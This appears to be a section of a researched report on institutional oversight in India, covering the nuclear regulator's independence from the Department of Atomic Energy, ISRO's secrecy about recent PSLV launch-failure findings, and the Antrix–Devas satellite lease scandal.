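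The Nuclear Power Corporation, which the DAE controls, gave a more useful reply in a letter that Frontline printed alongside Gopalakrishnan's response, under the title *An alarmist view on nuclear safety* (1999). The corporation said that 95 of about 130 issues in the review concerned its own plants, and that it had dealt with 78 of them and was working on the other 17. It denied that the DAE had pressured the board to suppress the report.

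If those figures are right, the list was real, the department did not ignore its regulator, and the corporation could fix most of the issues within four years, including some that earlier committees had raised long before. Nobody outside the department could check the figures, because the list was secret. The corporation could also speak only for its own plants. The remaining 35 or so issues were at other DAE installations, and Outlook names BARC among the places where the reviewers had wanted urgent action.

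### BARC leaves the board's remit

On 25 April 2000 the AEC's chairman, R. Chidambaram, signed a memorandum that transferred oversight of BARC from the board to an internal committee that BARC's director would appoint. According to Frontline's *A controversial decision* (2000), the transfer covered the research reactors at Trombay, a materials plant near Mysore, and the reprocessing plants at Trombay, Tarapur and Kalpakkam.

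Anil Kakodkar, BARC's director, said India's weapons programme required both safety and secrecy, and that BARC would keep to the board's radiation limits. The AERB's chairman, S. P. Sukhatme, supported the change, saying that the Prime Minister had approved it and that regulators in other nuclear weapons states also covered only civilian work. Kakodkar cited the United States, where the civilian regulator doesn't inspect the weapons laboratories. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because since 1988 the United States has had a separate outside board to advise on safety at its weapons sites. Kakodkar said most experts on BARC's committee would come from BARC and other parts of the DAE.

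K. S. Parthasarathy, the board's secretary, told the magazine that in 66 board meetings since 1987 no chairman of the AEC had influenced a decision. He added that nobody had ever appealed to the AEC against the board. The lack of appeals could mean that the department respected the board, or that the board never gave it an order it strongly objected to.

### Narora, Kalpakkam and Mayapuri

Three accidents show how the arrangement worked in practice. On 31 March 1993 two blades broke in a turbine at the Narora power station in northern India. The machine shook, hydrogen leaked and caught fire, and the fire burned through cables that carried both the main and the backup power. The plant had no electricity for about 17 hours. Operators shut the reactor down, climbed through the building with torches to release a chemical that would keep the reactor from restarting, and used diesel fire pumps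 to supply cooling water. No radiation escaped.

Nobody could have hidden the fire, and a committee of the AERB investigated it, as Gopalakrishnan says in Outlook's *'Threat Of A Serious Nuclear Accident Is Real'*. The committee's findings reached the public piecemeal, largely through the argument in Frontline between Gopalakrishnan and the corporation. The corporation wrote that the turbine's designers had advised a first inspection of the blades after 20,000 hours, but that the blades had failed after 16,000 because of unstable frequencies in the power grid. Gopalakrishnan answered that the engineers knew the grid was unstable, and that the Indian manufacturer had recommended a new blade design before the fire. The corporation denied his claim that the core had come close to melting. It later modified the blades at its other stations, so the investigation had some effect.

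The reprocessing plant at Kalpakkam was among those that left the board's remit in 2000. On 21 January 2003 workers there went to collect a sample of what they thought was mildly radioactive waste. A valve had failed and let in far more radioactive waste, and no monitor in the area warned them. They found out only when they processed the sample. Six workers had received roughly ten or more times the AERB's annual limit of 30 millisieverts. According to M. V. Ramana, BARC's managers then kept the plant running against the advice of a safety committee. He writes that the employees' union asked for a full-time safety officer, got no answer and went on strike, and that management transferred some of the organisers.

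The press reported the accident about six months after it happened, once the union had given journalists the details. BARC's director accepted that it was the worst case of radiation exposure in the history of the Indian programme, and blamed the workers' errors of judgement. BARC investigated itself, and the AERB had no authority to step in. But the board still oversaw the plant when it started running in about 1998, and had not made BARC install monitors either. Putting BARC back under the AERB would have given the workers somewhere else to complain, but it might not have prevented the accident.

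In early 2010 Delhi University auctioned an old laboratory irradiator that still contained radioactive cobalt, and workers at Mayapuri, a scrap market in Delhi, took it apart. Several people were badly injured and one died. A hospital treating one of the workers alerted the AERB in April. The AERB and the DAE sent teams to recover the cobalt, and investigators traced it to the university. The AERB announced its findings as it went along, and the government's auditors later wrote up the case.

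The AERB was much more open about Mayapuri than anyone had been about Kalpakkam, perhaps because a university had made the mistake and no promoter was trying to protect a programme. The board had lost track of a dangerous object because it had no complete list of the radioactive sources in the country.

### When the board got its way

The AERB could also win a dispute with the corporation. After the Kaiga collapse, the two sent the AEC different accounts of the cause. Gopalakrishnan says the AEC's members from outside the DAE rejected the corporation's account, which he calls a cover-up, and the AEC approved the AERB's. The corporation confirms that it had to redesign the domes at Kaiga and in Rajasthan to the AERB's satisfaction, and that this delayed the projects by three years. Deve Gowda put the cost of restoring the Kaiga dome at about 1.25 billion rupees.

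This case is the best evidence against the idea that dependent inspectors seldom overrule their parent agency on anything costly, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Concrete had visibly fallen, so nobody could argue that the design was sound, and senior officials from other departments were there to support the regulator. The regulator had not checked the design beforehand because it had almost no civil engineers.

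In March 2016 a coolant leak forced the first unit at Kakrapar to shut down. Its operator needed the AERB's consent to restart it and did not run it again until 2019, after replacing its coolant tubes. The AERB told Parliament in 2012 that it had ordered plants to shut or suspend work in extreme situations, and that stopping a reactor for even a week cost its owner far more than any fine.

No Indian power reactor has melted down or released dangerous amounts of radiation to the public since the first one opened in 1969. This is only weak evidence that the regulator is effective, because India would probably have had the same record with a mediocre one. Indian reactors have run for roughly 600 reactor-years in total. Worldwide, about five power reactors have suffered a severe meltdown in some 20,000 reactor-years, and at that rate India would have expected far fewer than one.

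### The 2012 audit

A much fuller test came from outside the department, in the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2012), which covers 2005–06 to 2011–12. The auditors read licence files, inspection records and committee minutes, and looked at emergency planning around three power stations. They did not judge the technical quality of the board's analysis, and they left out BARC because the board no longer regulated it.

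They found that the AERB was doing its routine job at power stations. Its licensing there followed procedure, and its inspections were as frequent as the norms required. The worst failures were in the places that use radiation outside the nuclear industry:

- About 91 per cent of the country's 57,443 medical X-ray facilities had never registered with the board.
- The board had not carried out 85 per cent of the inspections that international guidance suggested for industrial radiography and radiotherapy, and over 97 per cent of those for diagnostic X-rays.
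- In 2001 the Supreme Court had told every state to set up a radiation safety directorate. Eleven years later, two had done so.
- The board had not finished 27 of the 168 safety codes and guides that it had decided it needed, or the national safety policy that the 1983 order had told it to write.

The auditors also found gaps at the power stations. The operators measured their own workers' radiation doses, and the board only read the reports of on-site emergency drills. No Indian station had a dismantling plan, 13 years after the board issued a manual on the subject. The largest fine for breaking the safety rules was 500 rupees, and the power to impose it lay with the DAE, not the board.

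The Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that the AERB met none of four International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) criteria for a regulator's independence. The board was not separate from the bodies promoting nuclear power, its chairman had no secure term, it had no budget of its own, and it reported to the head of a department that it regulated. The auditors concluded that the board stood on "very tenuous ground" as an independent regulator.

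The board's defenders had two replies. The Centre for Air Power Studies' *CAG Appraisal of AERB* (2012) objected to judging a safety regulator by "counting and accounting". Parthasarathy (2012), in *CAGs Proliferation of Nuclear Errors*, wrote that the auditors lacked technical expertise, but agreed that the problems with X-ray units and uninspected radiation sources needed urgent correction. Both have a point about the limits of counting, since a thousand visits to dental clinics would do less for public safety than one good review of a reactor's cooling system. But the auditors had openly excluded technical quality from their assessment, and it takes no technical expertise to see that a board can't regulate clinics it doesn't know exist.

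The figures also suggest that the promoter-regulator conflict was only part of the problem. The AERB did worst at overseeing private X-ray clinics, which the DAE had no reason to protect. With about 300 engineers and scientists, the board concentrated on the reactors and largely neglected the rest. A fully independent board of the same size might well have done the same.

### How Parliament followed up

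The Public Accounts Committee questioned the DAE and the AERB on 26 October 2012. Business Standard's *PAC* (2012) reports that the AERB's chairman brought a 69-page response to the audit. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2013), the board claimed that it already had the legal status and independence it needed, and that its budget went to the AEC, not to the DAE. The DAE's secretary chaired the AEC, so this made little difference. He was franker, and told the committee that the kind of freedom people now wanted for the regulator "did not exist" when an earlier panel studied it in 1997.

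The board's officials told members that it had never imposed a fine. Nobody had invoked the penalty clauses of the 1962 Act in its 50 years. The board said it preferred to suspend licences. That is a reasonable way to deal with a power station, but it did little about the clinics that had no licence to suspend.

The Public Accounts Committee made 18 recommendations in December 2013. The DAE was supposed to reply within six months but took until the winter of 2018–19, according to the committee's *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2020). The committee accepted the action taken on nine recommendations, rejected the replies to seven, and had received only interim replies to the other two. By then the AERB had moved its licensing online and issued licences or registrations for more than 23,500 X-ray machines. Its staff had also sealed equipment at 68 clinics during surprise inspections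 in 2015 and 2016. So the audit produced results where the board could act alone, but the board's legal status, which only the government could change, had stayed the same.

### The regulator bill of 2011

The government had been considering a statutory regulator since Meckoni's report, and the auditors traced the proposal's progress. A committee under Raja Ramanna, a former chairman of the AEC, recommended changes to the law in 1997. The Cabinet asked for a full amendment in 2000, and a draft went to the law ministry in 2003. Then the government changed, and consultations started again. The DAE sent a note to the Cabinet in August 2007 and withdrew it in September. Manmohan Singh, who had asked for an independent inquiry in 1996, was Prime Minister from 2004 and therefore the minister responsible.

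The Mayapuri radiation accident restarted the process in 2010, and the Fukushima accident in March 2011 made it more urgent. The AEC amended and approved a draft that June, according to a Department of Atomic Energy cabinet note (2011), so the regulated body helped write the law for its regulator. The Nuclear Safety Regulatory Authority Bill went to the Lok Sabha in September.

The Nuclear Safety Regulatory Authority Bill of 2011 would have replaced the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) with an authority whose members served five-year terms and whose annual report went to Parliament. A Council of Nuclear Safety, under the Prime Minister, would have overseen safety policy and set up the committees that chose the members. Kalra (2012), in *Nuclear Safety Regulatory Authority Bill, 2011*, listed three weaknesses: the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) would sit on the council,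 the government could remove members without a judicial inquiry, and it could exempt any facility from the authority's oversight on grounds of national security. Gopalakrishnan (2011) wanted Parliament to appoint and remove the members instead.

The standing committee that studied the bill also found the proposed regulator somewhat lacking in independence, and the government prepared amendments. The government gave notice of the bill in three sessions of 2013, but the Lok Sabha never passed it, and it lapsed when the house dissolved in 2014. The DAE drafted another version in 2015. A committee of senior civil servants advised the department to reconsider, so it withdrew the draft and gave it to a panel under Ravi Grover, who had been one of the department's advisers at the 2012 hearing. In 2020 the government was still examining Grover's report.

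Foreign regulators joined Parliament and the auditors in asking for a new law. In March 2015 the IAEA, at India's invitation, sent a team of them to review the AERB, a peer review that the auditors had criticised the board for never requesting. The team praised the board's experienced staff and its use of lessons from other countries' reactors. It also recommended that the government write the board's independence into law and that the board inspect power stations more often. Invited reviewers tend to be polite, so their agreement with the auditors on independence carries weight. When the IAEA sent a follow-up team in June 2022, India still had no such law.

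### The regulator under the SHANTI Act

Down To Earth's *India's SHANTI Nuclear Bill triggers fears of safety, liability dilution* reports that both houses of Parliament passed the bill for the SHANTI Act within three days of its introduction in December 2025, without a standing committee studying it. The 2011 bill had spent six months with a committee, whose members found the weak points that the government then tried to amend.

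The Act gives the AERB the statutory basis that Meckoni's panel requested 44 years earlier. Oak and Budhwar (2026), in *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework*, list the board's powers to investigate, search, seize, issue binding directions and impose penalties. They argue that its statutory basis makes the board more independent of the DAE, and that foreign companies may see it as impartial. The first claim is partly right, since an executive order can no longer abolish the board. The government still grants and cancels the main licences, but anything that might expose people to radiation also needs a safety authorisation from the AERB, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*.

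PRS Legislative Research's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill* describes the rules on appointments and appeals. They compare with the earlier arrangements as follows.

| | 1983 order | 2011 bill (lapsed) | SHANTI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The government | The government, advised by committees that a council under the Prime Minister sets up | The government, advised by a committee that the AEC sets up |
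| Chairman's term | Up to three years, extendable | Five years | Three years, extendable by up to three |
| First appeal against the regulator | The AEC | An authority led by a senior judge | A council that the AEC's chairman leads |
| Penalties | Fine of up to 500 rupees, never used | Up to five years in prison | Financial penalties in four grades |

The new law's penalties are a clear improvement, but its appointment rules are weaker than those in the bill that lapsed. The Atomic Energy Commission forms the committee that proposes the regulator's chairman, and both the chairman and the one other full-time member must be eminent in nuclear energy. Most such people in India have made their careers in the Department of Atomic Energy. A chairman who wants a second term also has a reason to avoid disputes with the government during the first.

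Appeals against the board go first to the council that also hears complaints about secrecy orders. The council is headed by the AEC's chairman, who is also secretary of the department that owns the Nuclear Power Corporation. If the board refuses to let the corporation start a reactor, the corporation can appeal to a council led by the head of its own parent department. If the board closes a plant belonging to one of the private companies that the Act now admits, that company has to appeal to the head of a department that owns its largest competitor. The council's decisions can be appealed to the electricity tribunal and then the Supreme Court, an improvement on the old system, where appeals stopped at the AEC. A company with good lawyers will probably get a fair hearing in the end. People who live near a plant have less protection, because only officials authorised by the government or the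 board can start a prosecution under the Act.

The Act doesn't clearly settle BARC's position. It generally keeps old orders in force, so the 2000 memorandum probably still applies.

World Nuclear News reports that the public had three weeks to comment on the draft rules of August 2026. The rules would allow a foreign reactor design to be licensed only if the regulator in its country of origin had already approved it and a reactor of that design was operating somewhere. The AERB would then not have to judge an unfamiliar design on its own, but it would still have to decide whether the design suited an Indian site.

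The board will need help. A former director of radiological safety at the AERB, writing in the Deccan Herald in 2026, expects small reactors at 20 to 30 sites, most of them in private hands. He notes that American, British and Japanese regulators keep inspectors permanently at each power station, while the AERB's inspectors only visit periodically. He also says that the board has relied on the DAE for staff, and that reliance will continue under the Act until the board can recruit and train enough people of its own.

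## What happens to the findings when an Indian rocket fails?

ISRO's own Failure Analysis Committees investigate its failed launches, and the government decides whether to publish their findings. ISRO used to publish them within months. It has not published the cause of either of the last two PSLV failures, although the second destroyed foreign customers' satellites.

### How a Failure Analysis Committee works

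ISRO picks the committee's members, usually from its own current and retired engineers and from universities. The wreck normally lies at the bottom of the sea, so the committee works mainly from telemetry, the measurements a rocket radios to the ground during flight. It also reviews the records of how engineers prepared the rocket and ran the countdown. It can ask ISRO's teams to recreate the suspected fault on computers and on test stands.

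ISRO's *GSLV-F10/EOS-03 Mission Failure* shows how much a failure committee can uncover. On 12 August 2021 a GSLV rocket took off carrying the Earth observation satellite EOS-03. The lower stages worked, but 297 seconds into the flight the cryogenic upper stage began to malfunction, and ten seconds later the onboard computer aborted the mission. The committee found that pressure in the liquid hydrogen tank had not built up properly after lift-off. When the engine ignited, the pressure was too low for the pump inside the tank, and too little hydrogen reached the engine. The committee traced the low pressure to a leak in the valve that releases excess gas, probably from a damaged seal. Simulations and several ground tests supported this account.

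The committee finished its work on 24 March 2022, a little over seven months after the failure, and ISRO published a summary. The remedies it listed were a system to pressurise the tank before ignition, a stronger valve and more automatic checks before lift-off. An ISRO official had already given The Wire (2021) much the same explanation in December, so readers could check the leaked account against the official findings. ISRO was even quicker in 2006, when a GSLV failed on 10 July and DefenceTalk's *GSLV-F02 Failure Analysis Committee Report* (2006) carried the committee's findings on 8 September.

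ISRO wrote these summaries itself, and they covered valves and pressures rather than who had made a mistake. Still, they are good evidence that an agency insulated from outside oversight doesn't always conceal its failures, since in 2006 and 2022 ISRO answered to the Prime Minister and judged its own failures, just as it does now.

### A loose connector on NVS-02

On 29 January 2025 another GSLV put a navigation satellite, NVS-02, into a long elliptical orbit. The satellite was supposed to climb from there using its own engine, but the engine never fired because an oxidiser valve stayed shut. According to The Week's *ISRO reveals the tiny glitch that doomed the NVS-02* (2026), a former ISRO chairman, A. S. Kiran Kumar, led the investigating committee.

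ISRO published the outcome on 25 February 2026, almost thirteen months after the launch. ISRO's *NVS-02 Spacecraft* (2026) explains that the electrical signal to open the valve never arrived, most likely because contacts in a connector had come loose on both the main circuit and the backup. Rediff's *ISRO Reveals Connector Flaw Behind NVS-02* (2026) notes that ISRO didn't say what had loosened them. The cause matters because a backup is of little use if one fault can disable both circuits.

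ISRO's engineers acted on the findings before the public release. They made the recommended changes to CMS-03, a communications satellite that ISRO launched on 2 November 2025, and its valves worked.

### Two failures in the same stage

The third of the PSLV rocket's four stages is a solid-fuel motor. On 18 May 2025, pressure in this motor dropped during the PSLV-C61 mission, and India lost EOS-09, a radar satellite that could image the ground through cloud and darkness. The mission had cost about 8.5 billion rupees. ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, told reporters that ISRO would share the root cause once it had found it, according to The Siasat Daily's *ISRO forms panel to probe PSLV mission failure*.

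More than half the members of the expert committee reportedly came from outside ISRO, from institutions such as the Indian Institute of Science and the Indian Institutes of Technology, according to Gujarat Samachar's *ISRO sets up expert committee to investigate PSLV-C61 launch failure* (2025). The committee was due to report by mid-June. The agency also set up internal committees. ISRO sources told NDTV that the PSLV would stay on the ground until the expert committee had reported and ISRO had fixed the problem.

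The report went to the Prime Minister's Office (PMO), where, according to The Week (2026), it was still pending when the PSLV flew again eight months later. The government has never published it. Outsiders know about its contents only from unnamed sources quoted in *The Puzzling Failure of PSLV-C62* (Jagannathan, 2026). They said the committee wanted ISRO to replace the third stage's graphite nozzle with one made of carbon-carbon composite, a lighter and more heat-resistant material that would be harder for hot gas to burn through. ISRO reportedly made the change.

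On 12 January 2026 the next PSLV, carrying 16 satellites on the C62 mission, veered off course near the end of its third-stage burn. The main satellite, EOS-N1, was a surveillance satellite built by India's defence research organisation. Others belonged to Indian start-ups and to customers from countries including Thailand, Nepal, Spain and Brazil. ISRO had been launching foreign satellites since 1999 and had never before lost one in a launch failure, according to The Space Review's *The PSLV-C62 failure marks a setback for India's space ambitions* (2026). Narayanan made a short statement and took no questions.

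One customer, the Spanish company Orbital Paradigm, was more forthcoming. It had a small re-entry capsule on the rocket, which sent back 190 seconds of data. According to Rediff's *PSLV-C62 Failure* (2026), the company reported that the rocket's fourth stage had started up while the vehicle was already falling.

### The second inquiry

On 2 February Jitendra Singh, the junior minister for space, announced that outsiders would review the failures. He said that the two had different causes and that engineers had fixed the first problem, according to ThePrint's *The two PSLV failures were not related* (2026). He hoped for another launch in June.

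The outside committee had a wider task than a normal failure investigation. According to The Hindu's *Committee to probe 'systemic issues' behind repeated failure of PSLV rocket* (2026), it would look for organisational problems in how ISRO made, bought and assembled parts, and would report before April. K. VijayRaghavan, a biologist and former principal scientific adviser to the government, chaired it, with S. Somanath, who had led ISRO until January 2025, as co-chairman.

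VijayRaghavan had no stake in the PSLV, but Somanath had run ISRO until four months before the first failure, so the committee may well have had to judge procedures from his own time. It was also due to report to Narayanan, the head of the organisation under review. Somanath's experience was surely useful, since few people outside ISRO understand large solid-fuel motors. But the committee had much the same problem as the nuclear regulator, whose reviewers mostly came from the department they reviewed.

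The National Security Adviser, Ajit Doval, who sits on the Space Commission, had visited the rocket centre in Kerala after the failure. Kerala Kaumudi reported that he was looking into possible sabotage and that there was no sign of any. So the Prime Minister's circle took an interest, and it could ask for the first report, summon experts and send a powerful official to the site without telling the public anything.

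The June launch never happened. ISRO resumed launches on 4 September with a GSLV carrying the successor to the satellite lost in 2021, and on 31 October another GSLV launched the navigation satellite NVS-03. On 12 November ISRO test-fired a new version of the PSLV's third stage on the ground. It said it had modified the nozzle, strengthened the joints, added backup seals, and revised its checks on raw materials, assembly and transport. But it didn't say what had caused either failure or mention the outside committee, according to Jspace News' *ISRO completes static test of strengthened PSLV third stage* (2026). As far as is publicly known in early December 2026, ISRO has released neither PSLV report. Nexithon Technologies' *ISRO's PSLV Is Grounded. January Is the Reliability Test* (2026) says ISRO hopes to fly the rocket in January 2027 but has not confirmed the date.

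| Failure | What ISRO has published about it | Next flight after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| GSLV-F10, August 2021 | Cause, tests and remedies, after seven months | Success in 2023 |
| NVS-02, January 2025 | Likely cause and a brief account of the remedy, after thirteen months | CMS-03's valves worked in November 2025, before publication |
| PSLV-C61, May 2025 | A drop in motor pressure, but no cause | PSLV-C62 failed in January 2026 |
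| PSLV-C62, January 2026 | A list of changes to the third stage, after ten months, but no cause | Planned for early 2027 |

### Did secrecy cause the second loss?

The day after the second failure, an editorial in The Hindu blamed it partly on secrecy about the first and an apparent rush to launch. Aspirion's *Troubling repeat* (2026) summarises the editorial, including its concern that a more secretive ISRO will learn less from its mistakes. The Week described the same complaint as "launching without learning".

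The simple version of this can't be right, because the people who built the second rocket already had the findings from the first failure. They reportedly changed the nozzle as the committee had advised. Bharadwaj adds that ISRO held seven readiness reviews before C62, more than for any earlier PSLV. Publishing findings doesn't guarantee success either. The GSLV failed twice in a row in 2010, during the years when ISRO was publishing its findings. Engineers also repaired the NVS-02 fault without the findings being published.

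ISRO could have had the report and still lost the rocket for several reasons. The committee may have blamed the wrong part, or it may have been right about the nozzle and the replacement may have had its own weakness. The second fault may have been unrelated to the first, as Singh maintains, or both may have come from poor quality control, which would explain why ISRO has since tightened its checks on materials and assembly. ISRO's list of changes is consistent with any of these explanations.

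Outside review might have helped in most of these cases, because an agency that expects questions from outsiders has a reason to answer them before the launch. The committee had university members, but it had finished its job by the time ISRO had to decide whether the repair was good enough to fly. If ISRO had published a summary like the one in 2022, specialists elsewhere could have asked whether the evidence pointed to the nozzle, and whether anyone had fired the new version on the ground under flight conditions. The experts who had written the recommendations could have said in public whether ISRO had carried them out properly.

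But we don't know whether anybody would have asked the right question, or whether ISRO would have listened. Every reader of a published report could have missed an unrelated defect in a single motor. The evidence supports a narrower criticism. Secrecy removed a possible check on the decision to fly, and customers had to make their own decisions without information that ISRO and the PMO had.

Secrecy also leaves rumours unanswered. A sceptical Mathrubhumi column about conspiracy theories mentions an allegation that somebody manipulated the recommendations after the first failure. No public evidence supports the allegation, and ISRO could settle the matter by publishing the recommendations.

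### Defence, reputation and the customers

Defence is the most obvious reason to withhold the reports, but it seems a weak one. Both PSLVs carried surveillance satellites, but the fault lay in the rocket, and a report on a motor need not describe the satellite. In 2022 ISRO explained the loss of EOS-03, which also had strategic uses, according to The Space Review.

A better argument for withholding the findings is that solid-fuel motors also power missiles, and governments try to stop components such as heat-resistant nozzles from spreading. A full report might contain test data and manufacturing details that would help a foreign missile programme. But ISRO could remove those details and publish the cause and the remedy in general terms. In November 2026 it announced changes to the nozzle, the seals and the inspections, and a sentence explaining why they were needed would reveal little more.

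ISRO also has a business to protect. Kerala Kaumudi reported that the PSLV had orders for 18 launches in 2026, but it has flown only once. An analyst quoted by The Week expected insurance premiums on Indian launches to rise by 20 to 30 per cent. A frank account of bad workmanship could have hurt the business further and helped rival launch companies.

Customers and insurers nevertheless need the information to estimate the chance of another failure. A start-up, for example, has to decide whether to put its only satellite on the next PSLV and whether to pay for insurance. Bharadwaj found that none of the Indian companies on C62 had insured their satellites, because they couldn't find affordable cover, and that Thailand's space agency was the only foreign customer that had. Private customers therefore bore most of their own losses, though they hadn't been able to assess the launch's main known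 risk. ISRO may have briefed some of them privately, but a briefing from the seller is a poor substitute for findings that an insurer can examine.

Withholding findings may not protect a rocket's reputation for long, either. Srimathy Kesan, the founder of Space Kidz India, told The Week that Europe's Ariane 5 rocket recovered quickly after a 2018 launch put satellites in the wrong orbit, because its operators investigated promptly and openly. She contrasted Ariane 5 with Vega, a smaller European rocket, and said that even a capable rocket can lose its market if repairs are slow or opaque. Singh said in February that no foreign customer had withdrawn from ISRO's coming launches. That suggests the damage was limited at first, but at the time he still expected the PSLV to fly in June.

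The law doesn't explain ISRO's silence, because ISRO, unlike the DAE, has no secrecy law of its own, and the government was as free to publish in 2025 as in 2022. In an interview with The Wire (2026), The Hindu's science editor linked the lack of transparency to Narayanan's time as chairman. The editor may be right, but because the first PSLV report went to the PMO, outsiders can't tell whether Narayanan withheld it or was waiting for permission. A citizen can still request both reports under the RTI Act and appeal to the information commission if ISRO refuses.

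## Who could question the space department's commercial dealings?

In January 2005 ISRO's commercial company agreed to lease most of the capacity of two satellites to a start-up that was about a month old. The Department of Space did not name the customer when it asked the Cabinet to pay for the first satellite. The government cancelled the deal in 2011. The start-up and its investors have since won three arbitration awards, and the largest is now worth more than $2 billion with interest.

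### A lease without a tender

Antrix Corporation, which the government wholly owns, sells ISRO's launches, satellite images and satellite capacity. In April 2004 Forge Advisors, an American consultancy, proposed a service that would send video and internet data to phones and vehicles by satellite, supplemented by ground transmitters. ISRO's chairman, G. Madhavan Nair, appointed a committee to examine the idea. That December Forge set up an Indian company, Devas Multimedia, whose first two shareholders were former ISRO employees. The committee reported in January 2005, and Antrix signed the contract with Devas on 28 January.

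The American judge Lucy Koh (2026) summarises the terms in *Devas Multimedia Private Limited v. Antrix Corp. Ltd*. Antrix would build, launch and operate two satellites and lease Devas 70 megahertz of S-band spectrum, a range of radio frequencies that many companies want because it suits both satellites and mobile phone networks. For each satellite, Devas would pay 20 million dollars in advance and then 9 million a year for 12 years, or 256 million dollars for the two.

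Much of what the public knows about the deal comes from the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report on hybrid satellite digital multimedia broadcasting service agreement with Devas* (2012). The auditors explain that ISRO's customers normally either paid for a whole satellite or leased part of one under a standard contract with strict conditions. Devas got nearly the whole of two satellites at public expense, and could pass its rights on to others without asking Antrix.

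Few people outside ISRO had reason to hear of the deal. ISRO had talked only to Forge Advisors and not invited other bids. The law ministry normally approved the standard leases, but neither it nor the Space Commission's Member for Finance vetted this one. Antrix signed the contract, although the government's satellite policy required the department to sign such leases.

The department told the auditors that it had wanted technology that India could not get otherwise. It also said that it had leased only satellite capacity, and that Devas still needed licences from the telecommunications and broadcasting authorities. That is true, but the contract made Antrix, the government's own company, responsible for getting the frequency clearances, and the departments that had to grant them did not know Antrix had promised this.

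### What the Cabinet was told

Satish Dhawan held three posts at once when he ran the space programme in the 1970s. Nair held five, and he dealt with Devas in all of them.

| Nair's post | What he did about Devas |
|---|---|
| Chairman of ISRO | Appointed the committee that assessed the proposal and negotiated the price, without a financial expert on it |
| Chairman of Antrix | Authorised the company to sign the contract |
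| Secretary of the Department of Space | Sent the Cabinet a note that did not mention Devas |
| Chairman of the Space Commission | Chaired the meetings that approved the two satellites, in May 2005 and October 2009 |
| Chairman of the INSAT Coordination Committee | Called no meetings after June 2004 |

The INSAT Coordination Committee brought together the secretaries of six departments, including telecommunications and broadcasting, and decided how much satellite capacity private users could have. If the committee had met, the officials with the most reason to object to the lease would have seen it.

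In November 2005 the department asked the Cabinet for 2.69 billion rupees to build the first satellite, GSAT-6. An internal project report had stated that the satellite was for Devas, but the summary that went to the Cabinet left this out and referred instead to "several firm expressions of interest by service providers". When the finance ministry asked how much the satellite would earn, the department gave a figure based on its "existing MOUs with users". Devas was the only user, and it had signed ten months earlier.

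The Cabinet never considered the second satellite, GSAT-6A. By 2009 the Space Commission could approve projects of up to 1.5 billion rupees on its own, and the department estimated this one at 1.47 billion. The department left out insurance, reasoning that Devas would pay for it, and put several other items below their cost on the nearly identical first satellite. The auditors calculated that a consistent estimate would have been at least 570 million rupees higher, enough to require Cabinet approval.

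The Space Commission was no better informed, although its members included the cabinet secretary, the finance secretary, the National Security Adviser and the Prime Minister's principal secretary. The papers for both meetings did not mention Devas. The telecommunications department also got misleading answers when it asked in 2008 whether the space department could spare some S-band spectrum. Nair replied that the satellite would serve different customers, and another official said that All India Radio was already using part of the band.

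Manmohan Singh was Prime Minister throughout, and therefore also the minister for space. The auditors do not suggest that he knew about the contract. A minister who ran only one department might have asked who the customers were, but Singh also had to run the government, and the officials who could have asked on his behalf were reading the same papers as he was.

The space department's insulation only partly explains what happened. The Cabinet, the finance ministry and the coordination committee all had a say over the satellites, much as they would over an ordinary ministry's project, and the department got past them by withholding facts. An ordinary ministry could also mishandle spectrum. In 2012 the Supreme Court cancelled 122 mobile phone licences because of how the telecommunications department had issued them in 2008. But that department's minister had to resign, while the space department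 had no minister of its own to take the blame. Concealment was also much easier because one person was in charge of five bodies and nobody else had to agree to it.

### How the deal came out

Nair retired at the end of October 2009, and K. Radhakrishnan succeeded him. In December ISRO asked B. N. Suresh, a former head of its rocket centre, to review the contract. He reported in June 2010, and in July the Space Commission agreed to annul the contract. The government's auditors began their own work the same month.

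ISRO found the problem itself, but only after a change of chairman, and it did not tell the public. Devas had already tested its service on the ground and raised money from foreign investors, including Deutsche Telekom. The department was still consulting law officers and preparing a note for ministers when, on 7 February 2011, the newspaper BusinessLine reported that auditors were looking into a possible loss of two trillion rupees. Within two weeks the Cabinet Committee on Security decided to cancel the contract. On 25 February Antrix told Devas that the government had decided not to provide an orbital slot in the S-band for commercial use.

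The press reports cannot have caused the cancellation, since the Space Commission had approved it seven months earlier. But they probably sped it up, and they forced the government to explain itself. The government set up one review that month and another in May.

### How much did the state stand to lose?

The two-trillion figure does not appear in the final audit, which is more careful. The auditors put the cost of the two satellites at 12.5 billion rupees and Devas's payments at 11.2 billion. The cost included a 15 per cent return for the department and a commission for Antrix, without which it would have been 9.5 billion. The department replied that the payments would rise with inflation to 13.1 billion. The auditors answered that costs would rise too, and that the department had underestimated the cost of running the satellites by 4.5 billion. On these numbers the deal was poor but far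 from ruinous.

The bigger question is what the spectrum was worth. In 2010 the government raised 385 billion rupees by auctioning frequencies for wireless broadband. The auditors pointed out that Devas would have had 70 megahertz and paid nothing for entry. But the auction winners could build a network of towers, and Devas did not have permission to build one. In January 2009 a technical committee had said that Devas should not transmit from the ground in that band. The auditors' own comparison shows that satellite television companies had paid nothing for spectrum either. Devas therefore held something between an ordinary satellite lease and a very cheap mobile licence, depending on what permissions it could get later.

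Investors seem to have thought the permissions were likely. Before Devas had sold any service, three foreign companies paid 5.76 billion rupees for a little over half of its shares. An Antrix executive proposed changing the lease renewal terms to "reassure the investors", and Nair approved the change in 2006.

The department disputed some of the calculations but accepted most of the facts. The auditors recommended that one person should no longer hold all the crucial posts, and noted that the government had gone only a small way towards this by giving Antrix its own full-time chairman. In *Management of satellite capacity for DTH service by Department of Space* (2014), they severely criticised how the department planned, allocated and leased capacity for satellite television, according to the trade report *CAG hauls up DoS on DTH satellite capacity management*. This suggests the weaknesses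 were not confined to one unusual customer.

### What happened to the scientists

In September 2011, a team led by Pratyush Sinha, a former head of the government's anti-corruption commission, found Nair and three other retired officials responsible for wrongdoing in the deal, and four more responsible for failing to act. By January 2012 the government had barred Nair and the other three from government jobs, committees and consultancies.

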